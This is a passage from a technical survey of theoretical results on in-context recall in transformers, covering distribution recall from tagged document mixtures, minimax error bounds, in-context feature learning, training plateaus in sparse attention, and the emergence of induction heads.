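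They also point out that fitting the pairs perfectly can be useless. Suppose a layer has one head, with $k = W_k x$ and $v = W_v x$ for every token $x$, and $W_k$ is invertible. Then $v = W_v W_k^{-1} k$ in every prompt, so the perfect map is always the same and contains no information about the prompt. If the keys are shorter than the token vectors, as is usual with several heads, a key no longer determines its token, and the best map can depend on the prompt. A better fitting procedure therefore helps only if training has also produced keys and values worth memorizing.

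Agents can instead write notes to external storage and search them. McDermott and colleagues argue that notes preserve episodes without turning them into general knowledge, and that an agent cannot reread a lifetime of notes before each action. But a search does not require rereading everything, and it can find an exact detail from long ago that a fixed-size state may have lost. McDermott and colleagues accept that the two kinds of memory could work together, and concede that researchers have mostly tested parametric memories in models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

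## Recalling a whole distribution from a mixture

Some questions about a prompt take little memory to answer, however long the prompt is. For example, a model needs only one running average to report what share of a document's words are angry. Kawata and Suzuki build their general form of the recall-and-predict task on questions of this kind. The relevant part of the prompt is a whole document, and the answer depends on that document only through the distribution of its tokens.

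### Documents with tags

A prompt contains $I$ documents, and each token is a pair $(v, z)$. The tag $v$ is a vector of length 1 that all tokens of a document share, and it might represent the document's topic. The content $z$ varies from token to token and comes from the document's own distribution $\mu_i$. As a document gets longer, the share of its tokens in any region settles at the probability that $\mu_i$ gives to that region. Kawata and Suzuki go straight to this limit and replace each document with its distribution. The prompt then becomes a mixture:

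$$\nu = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \delta_{v_i} \otimes \mu_i$$

A sample from $\nu$ is a token drawn at random from a randomly chosen document. The symbol $\delta_{v_i}$ means that every token from document $i$ has the tag $v_i$. The query has the tag $v_{i^*}$ of one document and zeros in place of content. The answer is $F(\mu_{i^*}, v_{i^*})$ plus Gaussian noise.

For a small example, let the contents be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the prompt contain two documents with the densities

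$$p_A(z) = \tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin(\pi z) + \tfrac12 \sin(2\pi z), \qquad p_B(z) = \tfrac{\pi}{2}\sin(\pi z)$$

Document A leans toward smaller numbers, and document B is symmetric around 0.5. If the task is to give the average content of the queried document, the answer is 0.42 for A and 0.50 for B. A model that ignores the tags can only compute the average of the whole mixture, 0.46.

A distribution records how often each content occurs but not in what order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same distribution unless the content vectors already include information about neighboring words. A single mention of a name is also lost, because one token in an infinitely long document has no weight.

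### Attention as an integral

For a prompt of this kind, the sums in softmax attention become integrals over $\nu$. With query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one head computes

$$\text{output}(\nu, x) = \frac{\int \exp(\langle Qx, Ky\rangle)\, V y \; d\nu(y)}{\int \exp(\langle Qx, Ky\rangle)\; d\nu(y)}$$

For a finite prompt, $\nu$ puts the same weight on every token, and the formula reduces to ordinary softmax attention. Writing every token twice changes neither $\nu$ nor the output. The formula therefore applies to prompts of any length, which is why the error bounds do not contain the number of tokens.

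### Three assumptions

Kawata and Suzuki assume that the densities are very smooth. They write each density as a sum of fixed basis functions, $p = \sum_j b_j e_j$, and require the coefficients to shrink quickly. In simplified form, the condition is

$$\sum_j \frac{b_j^2}{\lambda_j} \le R^2, \qquad \lambda_j \approx \exp(-c\,j^a)$$

so that no $b_j$ can exceed $R\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The numbers $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two contents, and $a$ sets how fast they decay. One of the paper's examples is the heat kernel, which describes how heat placed at one point of a rod spreads over time. On the interval from 0 to 1, its basis functions are the waves $e_j(z) = \sqrt2 \sin(j\pi z)$, and $a = 2$. With $\lambda_j = \exp(-j^2)$, the limit on the fourth coefficient is about 1,800 times smaller than the limit on the first. This is a strong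 assumption for text, since a vocabulary is a finite set of vectors and a distribution on a finite set has no smooth density.

The tags must also be well separated, meaning that any two have an inner product of at most zero, $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle \le 0$, and so are at least 90 degrees apart. The number of documents must be at most $d_1$, the number of entries in a tag.

Finally, the target must be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in its inputs causes at most a proportionally small change in the answer:

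$$|F(\mu, v) - F(\mu', v')| \le L\,\big(\|\mu - \mu'\| + \|v - v'\|\big)$$

The distance between distributions gives less weight to later coefficients in the series, so fine detail in a density has little influence on the answer. The average content meets this condition if the densities contain only the first few basis functions, as in the example. It does not for general densities, because the influence of $b_j$ on the average shrinks only like $1/j$, while its weight in the distance shrinks exponentially. Whether a certain content ever occurs does not meet the condition even in the simple case, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can flip the answer.

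### From infinitely many tokens to a few averages

The construction turns the recalled document into $D$ numbers:

1. A small feature network computes the first $D$ basis functions $e_1(z), \ldots, e_D(z)$ for every token and leaves the tag unchanged.
2. Attention compares only the tags. The query and key matrices multiply the tag by a number $\kappa$ and discard everything else. A token from the right document gets the score $\kappa^2$, and all other tokens get at most 0.
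3. Each of the $D$ heads averages one feature with the softmax weights. Nearly all the weight lies on the right document, spread evenly over its tokens, so head $j$ returns approximately $\int e_j(z)\,d\mu_{i^*}(z)$. Because the basis functions are orthonormal, this average is the coefficient $b_j$.
4. A prediction network computes the answer from $b_1, \ldots, b_D$ and the query.

In the example, the feature $e_1$ averages 1.11 for both documents, and $e_2$ averages 0.354 for A and 0 for B. The average content is $0.450\,b_1 - 0.225\,b_2$, which gives 0.42 for A and 0.50 for B. Two features and a linear prediction step are enough here. The theorem allows any Lipschitz function of the coefficients, which is much harder to learn.

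The selection step needs only moderately large scores. With ten documents, perpendicular tags and $\kappa^2 = 10$, the right document gets 99.96% of the weight. With a thousand documents it gets 95.7%, and increasing $\kappa^2$ to 15 raises this to 99.97%. To keep the selection error at $\varepsilon$, $\kappa^2$ only has to grow like $\log(I/\varepsilon)$.

Kawata and Suzuki argue informally that linear attention cannot select this way. Suppose two documents have opposite tags, $v_1 = -v_2$, and each weight equals the score. The right document then gets weight 1 and the other gets −1, so the layer returns half the difference between the two documents. In the example, the feature $e_1$ would be 0 instead of 1.11.

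This argument depends on the version of linear attention. With the weight $1 + s$ used by Duranthon and colleagues, the opposite tags get weights of 2 and 0, and the average over the two documents is exactly right. But this version also fails when a prompt contains both perpendicular and opposite tags, because the scores are then 1, 0 and −1, and a linear function that is zero at both 0 and −1 is zero everywhere. If all tags are perpendicular, weights proportional to the score are nonzero only for the matching tag, so softmax has an advantage only when the angles between tags vary.

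### How many features to keep

The error has two sources. Dropping all features after the first $D$ changes the answer by about $\exp(-D^a)$, with constants set to one. The network must also learn a function of $D$ numbers from $n$ training prompts, each with a noisy answer. (Here $n$ counts whole prompts, whereas in nearest-neighbor regression it counted examples within one prompt.) For a Lipschitz function of $D$ variables, the error falls roughly like

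$$n^{-1/D} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\log n}{D}\Big)$$

again without constants in the exponent. More features make the truncation error smaller and the estimation error larger. The two are equal when $D^a = (\log n)/D$, which gives

$$D = (\log n)^{1/(a+1)}, \qquad \text{error} \approx \exp\!\big(-c\,(\log n)^{a/(a+1)}\big)$$

Kawata and Suzuki call this $D$ the effective dimension. A document's distribution has infinitely many coefficients, but with $n$ training prompts it is worth using only about $D$ of them. For $a = 2$ and constants of one, the formulas give:

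| Training prompts $n$ | Effective dimension $D$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1.9 | 0.027 |
| A million | 2.4 | 0.0032 |
| A billion | 2.7 | 0.0005 |
| A trillion | 3.0 | 0.0001 |

The real constants are unknown, so only the pattern in these numbers is informative. The first thousandfold increase in data divides the error by about eight and the last by about five. In the long run the error falls more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, because the number of features worth learning keeps growing. Less smooth densities make the task harder. For example, with $a = 1$ and a trillion prompts, $D$ is 5.3 and the error is 0.005.

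The full proof reaches the same rate by counting how many clearly different functions the network can represent, since a larger class of functions takes more data to learn. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the prediction network needs about $\exp\big((\log 1/\varepsilon)^{1+1/a}\big)$ parameters, which is more than a trillion for $a = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The attention layer needs only about three heads, and its contribution to the count grows like a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Learning which part of the prompt to attend to therefore takes little data compared with learning what to predict. The prediction network can be very steep, which magnifies small errors in its inputs, so the earlier layers must be far more accurate than $\varepsilon$. This adds little to their size, which grows slowly with the accuracy required.

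### What the lower bound leaves out

Kawata and Suzuki also prove that no method can do much better. For every estimator, there is a target function on which its error is at least $\exp(-c'(\log n)^{a/(a+1)})$, where $c'$ is another constant.

The proof begins with an estimator that is given only the relevant document. Averaging the predictions of any full-mixture estimator over all possible irrelevant documents produces an estimator of this kind. The answer does not depend on the irrelevant documents, so averaging cannot increase the expected squared error. A lower bound on the error when only the relevant document is given therefore also holds when the estimator must find that document in the mixture.

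The remaining problem is regression on a distribution. The proof rescales the first $D$ coefficients so that they fill a $D$-dimensional cube evenly. Every Lipschitz function on the cube, once scaled down suitably, is then a possible target. The logarithm of the number of targets that differ from one another by at least $\varepsilon$ grows like $\exp\big(c(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{1+1/a}\big)$, and $n$ noisy answers contain too little information to tell these targets apart until $n$ is about that large.

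The lower bound measures how difficult prediction is once the recall has been done. Together with the upper bound, it shows that recall does not change the form of the rate when there are few documents. But the lower bound does not contain $I$, so it gives no information about how much harder the task becomes with more documents or more similar tags.

The two bounds match only in the power of $\log n$. For $a = 2$ and a trillion prompts, $(\log n)^{2/3}$ is 9.1. Constants of 1/2, 1 and 2 in front of it give errors of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001, respectively. "Minimax optimal", which usually means that a method attains the best possible worst-case rate, is therefore a weak claim here.

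The bounds also rest on different assumptions. The upper bound requires each $\mu_i$ to be a probability distribution, whereas the lower bound draws the coefficients at random and drops the condition that the density integrates to one. Kawata and Suzuki argue in a remark that this condition restricts only finitely many dimensions, while the difficulty comes from having infinitely many. That is plausible, but they do not prove the lower bound with the condition in place.

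### How many documents the theorem allows

If the answer depends on the tag as well as on the document, the prediction network has $D + d_1$ inputs, where $d_1$ is the number of entries in a tag. The rate stays the same only if $d_1$ grows no faster than $D$. The number of documents cannot exceed $d_1$, so the theorem allows only about $(\log n)^{1/(a+1)}$ documents. If the constants are one and $a = 2$, this means three documents for a trillion training prompts.

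A more general theorem in the appendix allows more documents, but the error shrinks more slowly. In the same example, it allows $(\log n)^{1/2} \approx 5$ documents, with an error of about $\exp(-(\log n)^{1/2}) \approx 0.005$ instead of 0.0001.

If the answer does not depend on the tag, as with a plain sentiment score, the prediction network can ignore the tag. The number of documents may then grow with $n$, as long as it grows more slowly than every power of $n$. For example, there could be $\exp(\sqrt{\log n})$ documents, or about 190 for a trillion prompts.

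The tight cap probably comes from the proof more than from the task. It limits the number of entries in a tag, which the separation condition ties to the number of documents. If tags could have inner products of up to 1/2, the number of possible tags would grow exponentially with $d_1$, and softmax could still separate them with scores twice as large.

With so few documents, recall also doesn't require a growing cache. A recurrent layer could keep $D$ running sums for each document, or nine numbers for three documents and three features. *Mamba as Measure-Valued Associative Memory* (2026) studies the same task for two-layer Mamba models, with separated tags and exponential decay, and shows that they too have a well-defined limit for infinitely long prompts. According to its title, these models also achieve minimax-optimal learning. If so, the rate isn't specific to softmax attention, although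 Mamba did much worse than a transformer on the recall tasks with many unrelated pairs.

### Training and finite documents

The upper bound concerns empirical risk minimization, which chooses the network with the lowest training error from a class whose size is fixed in advance. As Kawata and Suzuki note, an earlier analysis by Liu and Zhou kept the attention weights fixed, so learned selection is an advance. But the theorem doesn't address whether gradient descent finds such a network.

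The theorem also assumes exact averages, but real documents are finite and give only approximate ones, a case Kawata and Suzuki leave open. With 2,500 tokens from document A, the average of the feature $e_2$ is typically off by about 0.02, compared with a true value of 0.354. The error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the document's length, and a prediction network whose output changes sharply with its input could magnify it.

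### An experiment with two documents

Kawata and Suzuki tested the theory on a small synthetic task. Each prompt has 5,000 tokens, drawn in equal proportions from two documents tagged +1 and −1. The contents lie on a grid of 32 points between 0 and 1. The random densities are sums of 15 sine waves whose coefficients shrink like $\exp(-j^a)$, cut off below a small positive value and normalized. The target is the query's tag times a weighted sum of the squares of the random numbers behind the relevant density.

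The model has one attention layer with four softmax heads, small networks before and after it, and vectors with eight entries. Kawata and Suzuki trained it on 4 to 64 prompts and measured its error on 2,000 new ones. The error fell more slowly for smaller $a$, as the theory predicts. The experiment is too small to confirm the predicted rate. For $a = 1$, the theory predicts that the logarithm of the error is linear in $(\log n)^{1/2}$. Over the five sizes used, $(\log n)^{1/2}$ and $\log n$ have a correlation of 0.997, so an ordinary power law would fit about as well.

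The attention weights are more informative. After training on 64 prompts with $a = 1$, the average weights per token were:

| Head | Tokens with the query's tag | Tokens with the other tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000196 | 0.000204 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | almost 0 |

Each document has about 2,500 tokens, so a head that gives all its weight to one document averages 0.0004 per token. Heads 2 and 3 attend to the relevant document, as the construction requires. Head 1 attends to the irrelevant one, and head 0 shows no preference on average. The trained network can therefore separate the documents by tag, but its heads do not all behave the same way, unlike those in the construction.

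Kawata and Suzuki also randomly swapped queries between prompts, which raised the squared error from 0.0144 to 0.775. This shows that the network uses the query, but not that it uses the query for recall. The target's sign is the query's tag, so a wrong tag would give the wrong sign even in a network that attended to both documents equally. The task is also easier than the one in the theorem because every prompt contains the same two tags, which the network can learn in training.

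### Averaging without selection

The construction of Kawata and Suzuki computes features, selects a document and averages. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, had analyzed a network that averages without selecting. Their prompt contains $n$ noisy examples of one function, $f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j \psi_j(x)$. The basis functions $\psi_j$ are the same in every prompt, and the coefficients $\beta_j$ are new. A deep network computes $N$ features $\phi(x)$ of each input, and a single layer of linear attention predicts

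$$\hat y = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^n y_k\, \phi(x_k)^\top \Gamma\, \phi(x_{\text{query}})$$

where $\Gamma$ is a learned matrix. If the features are orthonormal and equal to the basis functions, and $\Gamma$ is the identity, the average of $y_k \phi_j(x_k)$ estimates $\beta_j$. The formula then adds up the estimated coefficients times the basis functions at the query. Every example in the prompt contributes, so there is nothing to find.

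Kawata and Suzuki say that this earlier work assumes sparse and orthonormal "recall candidates" because selecting with linear attention is difficult. In Kim and colleagues' paper, these conditions apply to the basis functions. Their paper has no competing documents, so it does not test whether linear attention can recall.

For a network that minimizes the training error on $T$ tasks, the expected squared error is at most of order

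$$N^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{N\log N}{n} + \frac{N^2 \log N}{T}$$

where $d$ is again the dimension of the inputs and $\alpha$ the smoothness of $f$. The terms come from using only $N$ features, from estimating their coefficients in the prompt, and from learning the network in training. Take $d = 3$, $\alpha = 3$ and 1,000 examples per prompt. With ten features and 10,000 training tasks, each term is 0.01, without the logarithms. With only 400 training tasks, the best balance of the first and last terms gives about 0.05 each, and longer prompts cannot remove that error.

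With enough training tasks, the error falls at the optimal rate of $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which Ching and colleagues also reach by fitting a polynomial to the examples near the query. A network can therefore reach this rate with or without searching for relevant examples, so we cannot tell from a low error which method it uses.

Training can also supply knowledge that the prompt lacks. Suppose the basis functions are rougher than in the standard case, with smoothness 1 instead of 3, while the coefficients shrink as before. With 1,000 examples, someone who didn't know the basis could reduce the error only to about 0.063, while a network that has learned the basis in training can reach 0.01. Kim and colleagues leave open a large gap in how many training tasks this takes, since their upper bound requires about a billion and their lower bound shows only that a hundred or more are necessary.

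Kim and colleagues also describe a limitation for functions that are smooth in most places but rough in a few. The best methods adapt their features to the rough places, which a network with fixed features cannot do. The paper attributes this limitation to in-context learning in general, because the weights do not change when the model reads a prompt. That reasoning applies to the paper's architecture, where the feature network processes each example separately, but a network whose features depend on the rest of the prompt can change its features without changing its weights.

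### Learning a direction from the prompt

*Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a softmax layer can extract such a feature from the prompt alone. The target is a single-index function, $f(x) = \sigma(\langle x, \beta\rangle)$. The input $x$ has $d$ Gaussian entries, but the output depends only on its component $z$ along one direction $\beta$, which changes from prompt to prompt. Given $\beta$, the remaining problem is one-dimensional.

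The direction can be hard to find from the data. For example, if $\sigma(z) = z^3 - 3z$, the average of $y \cdot z$ is exactly zero, so the correlation between labels and inputs does not reveal $\beta$. But $z^3 - 3z$ exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2, so the inputs with the highest labels all have a positive component along $\beta$, and averaging them reveals $\beta$.

Softmax attention does a gradual version of this when each token includes its label. The score of example $i$ then contains $y_i$, so its weight contains the factor $\exp(y_i/\rho)$ for some constant $\rho$, and examples with high labels count more. After training, the layer's output is approximately a constant plus a power of $\langle x, \beta\rangle$ for the query input $x$, and the next layer can learn $\sigma$ from this number. Unlike in recall by tag, the exponential is used here to transform the labels nonlinearly, which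 linear attention does not do.

If $\beta$ lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace for every prompt, the number of examples needed in the prompt grows as a power of $r$ rather than $d$. The exponent is proportional to the "generative exponent" of $\sigma$, which is the lowest degree at which some transformation of the labels reveals the direction. For $z^3 - 3z$, the generative exponent is 1 because $y^3 z$ has a nonzero average (324). For kernel methods with fixed features, the exponent is instead proportional to the polynomial's degree, which is 3 here.

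Unlike the proofs of the two minimization results, this proof follows an actual training procedure, which takes one gradient step on the attention matrix and then fits the output weights by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The theorem covers this simplified procedure for a one-layer model.

Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model with a standard optimizer on the same cubic function and measured how many examples it needed to reach a fixed error. The number grew with the dimension $d$ like $d^{1.13}$ to $d^{1.16}$, so doubling the dimension required about 2.2 times as many examples, compared with at least 2.8 times for methods that use labels only through correlations and eight times for kernel methods.

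## How training produces the ability to find the right item

An attention layer that can represent the best possible predictor may still take a long time to learn it. On recall tasks, the training loss often barely falls for thousands of steps, a period called the plateau, and then drops sharply. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain the plateau in *The emergence of sparse attention* using a model small enough to analyze by hand.

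### A model with two changing numbers

Their task is a simpler relative of single-location regression. A sequence has $T$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$, so that a token has a length of about 1. Only the last token matters: the target is $y^* = W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The model is

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

The model has one attention score $a_t$ for each position, regardless of which token is there. Training has to raise the score of the last position and bring $W$ close to $W^*$.

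At the start, $W$ is zero and all scores are equal. The irrelevant positions then keep equal scores throughout training, and $W$ remains a multiple of $W^*$. Two numbers therefore describe the whole model. The prediction weight $w$ is the size of $W$ in the direction of $W^*$, and its correct value is $\sqrt d$. The score gap $\Delta a$ is the last token's score minus that of any other token, and it gives the last token the attention weight $\alpha = 1/(1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$. With very small gradient steps, the two numbers change at the rates

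$$\dot w = \frac1d\left[\alpha\sqrt d - \alpha^2 w - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

$$\dot{\Delta a} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[\sqrt d - \alpha w + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right]$$

The terms with $T-1$ come from the irrelevant tokens. They limit the growth of $w$, because a larger $w$ amplifies the noise from those tokens, and they increase $\Delta a$, because attention to the last token reduces that noise.

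At the start of training, $w = 0$, so the output is zero wherever the model attends. Changing the attention therefore cannot lower the loss, and the rate of change of $\Delta a$ is exactly zero. The prediction weight $w$ does have a gradient, but it is weak because the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of the average that $W$ receives. Only after $w$ becomes positive does more attention to the last token lower the loss, and $\Delta a$ then begins to rise. This increases $\alpha$, which strengthens the gradient for $w$, and as $w$ grows faster, so does $\Delta a$. This feedback loop causes the sudden drop in the loss.

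After the drop, the prediction weight $w$ overshoots $\sqrt d$. While the last token has an attention weight of 0.9, the best value of $w$ is about $\sqrt d/0.9$, which makes up for the missing attention. Attention then approaches 1 more and more slowly, because the softmax flattens out, and $w$ falls back to $\sqrt d$.

### How long the plateau lasts

Early in training, $\alpha$ is approximately $(1 + \Delta a)/T$. If we keep only the largest terms for long sequences and high dimensions, the equations become

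$$\dot w = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{T\sqrt d}$$

with the solution $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. Time enters only through the product $\lambda t$, so the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $1/\lambda = T\sqrt d$. For 512 tokens with 64 entries each, $T\sqrt d$ is 4,096. Doubling $T$ gives 8,192, and so does quadrupling $d$.

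From this solution, Zucchet and colleagues calculate that the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time of about $\tfrac12 T\sqrt d\,\ln(2\varepsilon T\sqrt d)$. The logarithm comes from the approximation. In the model itself, attention grows exponentially with the score gap. Keeping the exponential, $\alpha \approx e^{\Delta a}/T$, gives $w^2 = 2\Delta a$ and a takeoff at $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;T\sqrt d \approx 1.25\,T\sqrt d$, with no logarithm. For $T = 4{,}096$ and $d = 64$, this puts the takeoff at 41,000 units of time. The law they fit to their simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, gives 44,000, and the formula with the logarithm gives 178,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.8$.

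However, the dependence on $d$ comes from the convention that every entry of a token has variance $1/d$. If the variance were 1, the loss and all its gradients would be $d$ times larger. At the same learning rate, the plateau would then last for a time proportional to $T/\sqrt d$, so it would be shorter in higher dimensions. The dependence on $T$ would stay the same.

### The same task in a transformer

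Zucchet and colleagues then used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, to train a standard transformer with two layers and four heads. They now placed the relevant token at a random position and marked it with an extra entry in its vector, which brings the task closer to single-location regression. The loss again plateaued and then dropped sharply, but with different exponents. They also trained transformers with one layer and one head to compare Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights.

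| Model | Exponent of $T$ | Exponent of $d$ | Doubling $T$ multiplies the plateau by | Quadrupling $d$ multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 5.98 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 6.15 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.07 | 1.44 | 2.10 | 7.36 |

With SGD, the exponent of $T$ is close to the theoretical value of 1, so Adam accounts for much of the difference in that exponent. Adam was also faster overall, up to almost 100 times faster on the hardest versions. The optimizer does not explain the exponent of $d$, which is far above 0.5 in all three transformers. The toy model therefore predicts which changes lengthen the plateau but not how much they lengthen it.

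The mismatch arises partly because the toy model never has to learn what a relevant token looks like. When the relevant position was the same in every sequence, the transformer's exponent of $T$ fell to about 0.3. The exponent was nearly the same with and without the marking entry, so the network had probably learned the position and ignored the mark. Learning to find a token by its content takes longer, and the difference grows with sequence length. The number of layers and heads had little effect.

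### When gradient descent finds both directions

A formula for the length of the plateau applies only if training eventually leaves it. Marion and colleagues prove that this happens for their erf predictor on single-location regression, under a condition on the starting point. They use projected gradient descent, which rescales $k$ and $v$, the estimates of the marking direction $k^*$ and the output direction $v^*$, to length 1 after every step. With a constant sharpness $\lambda$ (the factor that multiplies the scores) and small enough steps, $k$ and $v$ converge either to $k^*$ and $v^*$ or to $-k^*$ and $-v^*$. Both solutions give the same predictions because erf is an odd function.

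The theorem applies only when $k$ starts perpendicular to $v^*$, $v$ starts perpendicular to $k^*$, and $k$ and $v$ start perpendicular to each other. It holds for almost all such starts, but nobody can choose one without knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$. Random vectors in high dimensions come close to meeting these conditions, since two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.05. However, the proof does not cover starts that are only close. It also assumes exact gradients of the population risk and does not estimate how long training takes.

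Marion and colleagues therefore tested unrestricted random starts, with 400 dimensions, ten tokens and 30 runs per setting:

| Sharpness $\lambda$ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Falls from 1 to about 0.08 during training | Every run finds both directions |
| Constant at 0.9 | $v$ finds its direction, $k$ stops at an alignment of about 0.3, and the risk stays high |
| Constant at 0.1 | Some runs find both directions, and others end with no alignment at all, but the risk is low in every run |

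The risk can be low without any alignment only if $k$ and $v$ have at least partly swapped roles, so that $k$ has a component along $v^*$ and $v$ has one along $k^*$. When $\lambda$ is small, erf is almost linear, and each token contributes roughly $\lambda\,(X_\ell^\top k)(X_\ell^\top v)$ to the output. Exchanging $k$ and $v$ does not change this product.

In the successful runs, $v$ aligned much faster than $k$. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues also learns the prediction before the attention, but its $w$ can start from exactly zero because softmax gives every token a weight of $1/T$ from the beginning. An erf layer whose $k$ has no component along $k^*$ gives the informative token a weight of zero on average, so $v$ receives no learning signal until $k$ is at least slightly aligned with $k^*$. A random start supplies this slight alignment.

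The results also held in more realistic training. With small random batches and a decreasing $\lambda$, the predictor still recovered both directions, and a full transformer layer with softmax attention also learned them. In a variant with two informative tokens and two heads, the risk became low, but each head aligned only partly with its directions. Duranthon and colleagues trained softmax and linear attention with a different optimizer and also usually reached the best solution from random starts. The exceptions were mainly cases with a weak signal and a small penalty on large weights, where training did better when it started from the true directions.

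*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) analyzes a broader family of one-layer attention models that see each training sequence only once. It also divides training into two phases, in which the model first escapes an uninformative start and later aligns with the target.

When the training set is limited, the amount of data matters as well as the training time. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyze a network that has to find one marked token among $L$ and output its label. Each token has the same label in every sequence, so the network has to store the labels in its weights. For a network with $m$ hidden units, token vectors of $d$ entries, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $N$ training sequences, one of the conditions for success is that $N d\sqrt m$ be at least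 of order $V L^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When this is the strictest condition, doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of training sequences needed. The proof covers only three gradient steps, but experiments with longer training showed similar scaling.

### Repetition within a prompt and across prompts

If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in a sequence, uniform attention gives it a total weight of $B/T$ instead of $1/T$. Both rates in the early equations become $B$ times larger, and the plateau length becomes proportional to $T\sqrt d/B$. The equations therefore predict the same plateau length for four copies among 512 tokens as for one among 128. In the two-layer transformer, the plateau length scaled as $B^{-0.80}$, so four copies cut it to about a third.

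Repetition across prompts works differently. With probability $p$, Zucchet and colleagues replace the relevant token with one fixed vector, the same in every sequence where it appears. Text collections contain this kind of repetition when they mention some people far more often than others. The part of $W$ that handles the fixed vector gets more training signal and grows faster. Attention can then start to rise before the rest of $W$ has learned much, and the higher attention speeds up the rest. The calculated plateau is proportional to

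$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

For $d = 256$, a probability of 0.1 shortens it by a factor of 1.8, and a probability of 0.5 by a factor of 8. At $p = 1$ the dimension has no effect, because the model has only one direction to learn.

The gain from repetition is temporary. A sequence with the fixed vector contains no information about how $W^*$ acts on other directions, so at $p = 0.5$ half of the training data is useless for learning that. Once attention is on the right position, a model trained on varied data improves faster and overtakes one trained with repetition. In the toy model, repetition only delays the final solution, but larger networks can also overfit to the repeated items, which lowers their accuracy on new ones.

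### Two lookups that have to be learned together

The copying form of associative recall needs both attention patterns of an induction head, the linking of values to keys and the selection by the query. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this task and measured the number of steps until it reached an accuracy of 5%. The best fit was

$$0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

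where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the time by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by 4.8. There was only one sudden improvement, because both patterns formed at the same time, the linking in layer 3 and the selection in layer 4.

The paper suggests that each pattern adds its own share to the large exponent. A theorem supports this idea. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a two-layer attention network that starts with all weights at zero and has to return the label paired with a queried item. Items and labels are random vectors whose distribution looks the same after any rotation. Because of this symmetry, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, however large the network is.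 In experiments only three of them became large, and together these form an induction head:

1. The output weight passes on whatever the second layer retrieves. It emerges after a time proportional to the number of pairs $N$.
2. The second-layer weight makes the query attend to the label whose attached item matches. It emerges after a time proportional to $N^2$.
3. The first-layer weight makes each label attend to the item before it. It emerges last, also after a time proportional to $N^2$.

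Untrained attention returns an average of the prompt, in which the right label has a share of roughly $1/N$. This share is enough for the output weight to start growing. The second layer's gradient is smaller, of order $1/N^2$, because the layer attends to the right label with a weight of about $1/N$, and the untrained first layer has attached the matching item to that label with a strength of only about $1/N$. Once the second layer works, the first layer gets a strong gradient and learns quickly.

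The proof of these times assumes that the network trains only the three numbers, that all vectors are perpendicular, and that the query always refers to the last pair. The exponent of 2 is close to the measured 2.25. But a single lookup in the two-layer transformer had an exponent of 0.80, and two would add up to only 1.6, so adding exponents is a rough guide at best. Singh et al. (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, also found three interacting parts by holding some of a network's activations fixed during training.

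Repetition also sped up learning on this task. Repeating the query's pair within training prompts made recall appear up to four times sooner, and using two particular tokens as queries more often than others made it appear up to twice as soon. Both results come from tests on prompts without repetition. But too much repetition taught the network a shortcut. If the queried pair occurs several times in a prompt, the most frequent value is the right answer, so the network can find it without using the query.

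### Which data favor recall from the prompt

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) first linked repetition to in-context learning in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either store the labels in its weights or look them up in the prompt. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be labeled appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not find the answer just by picking the most frequent label. To test whether the network could look up labels in the prompt, they used new characters and assigned the labels afresh in every prompt.

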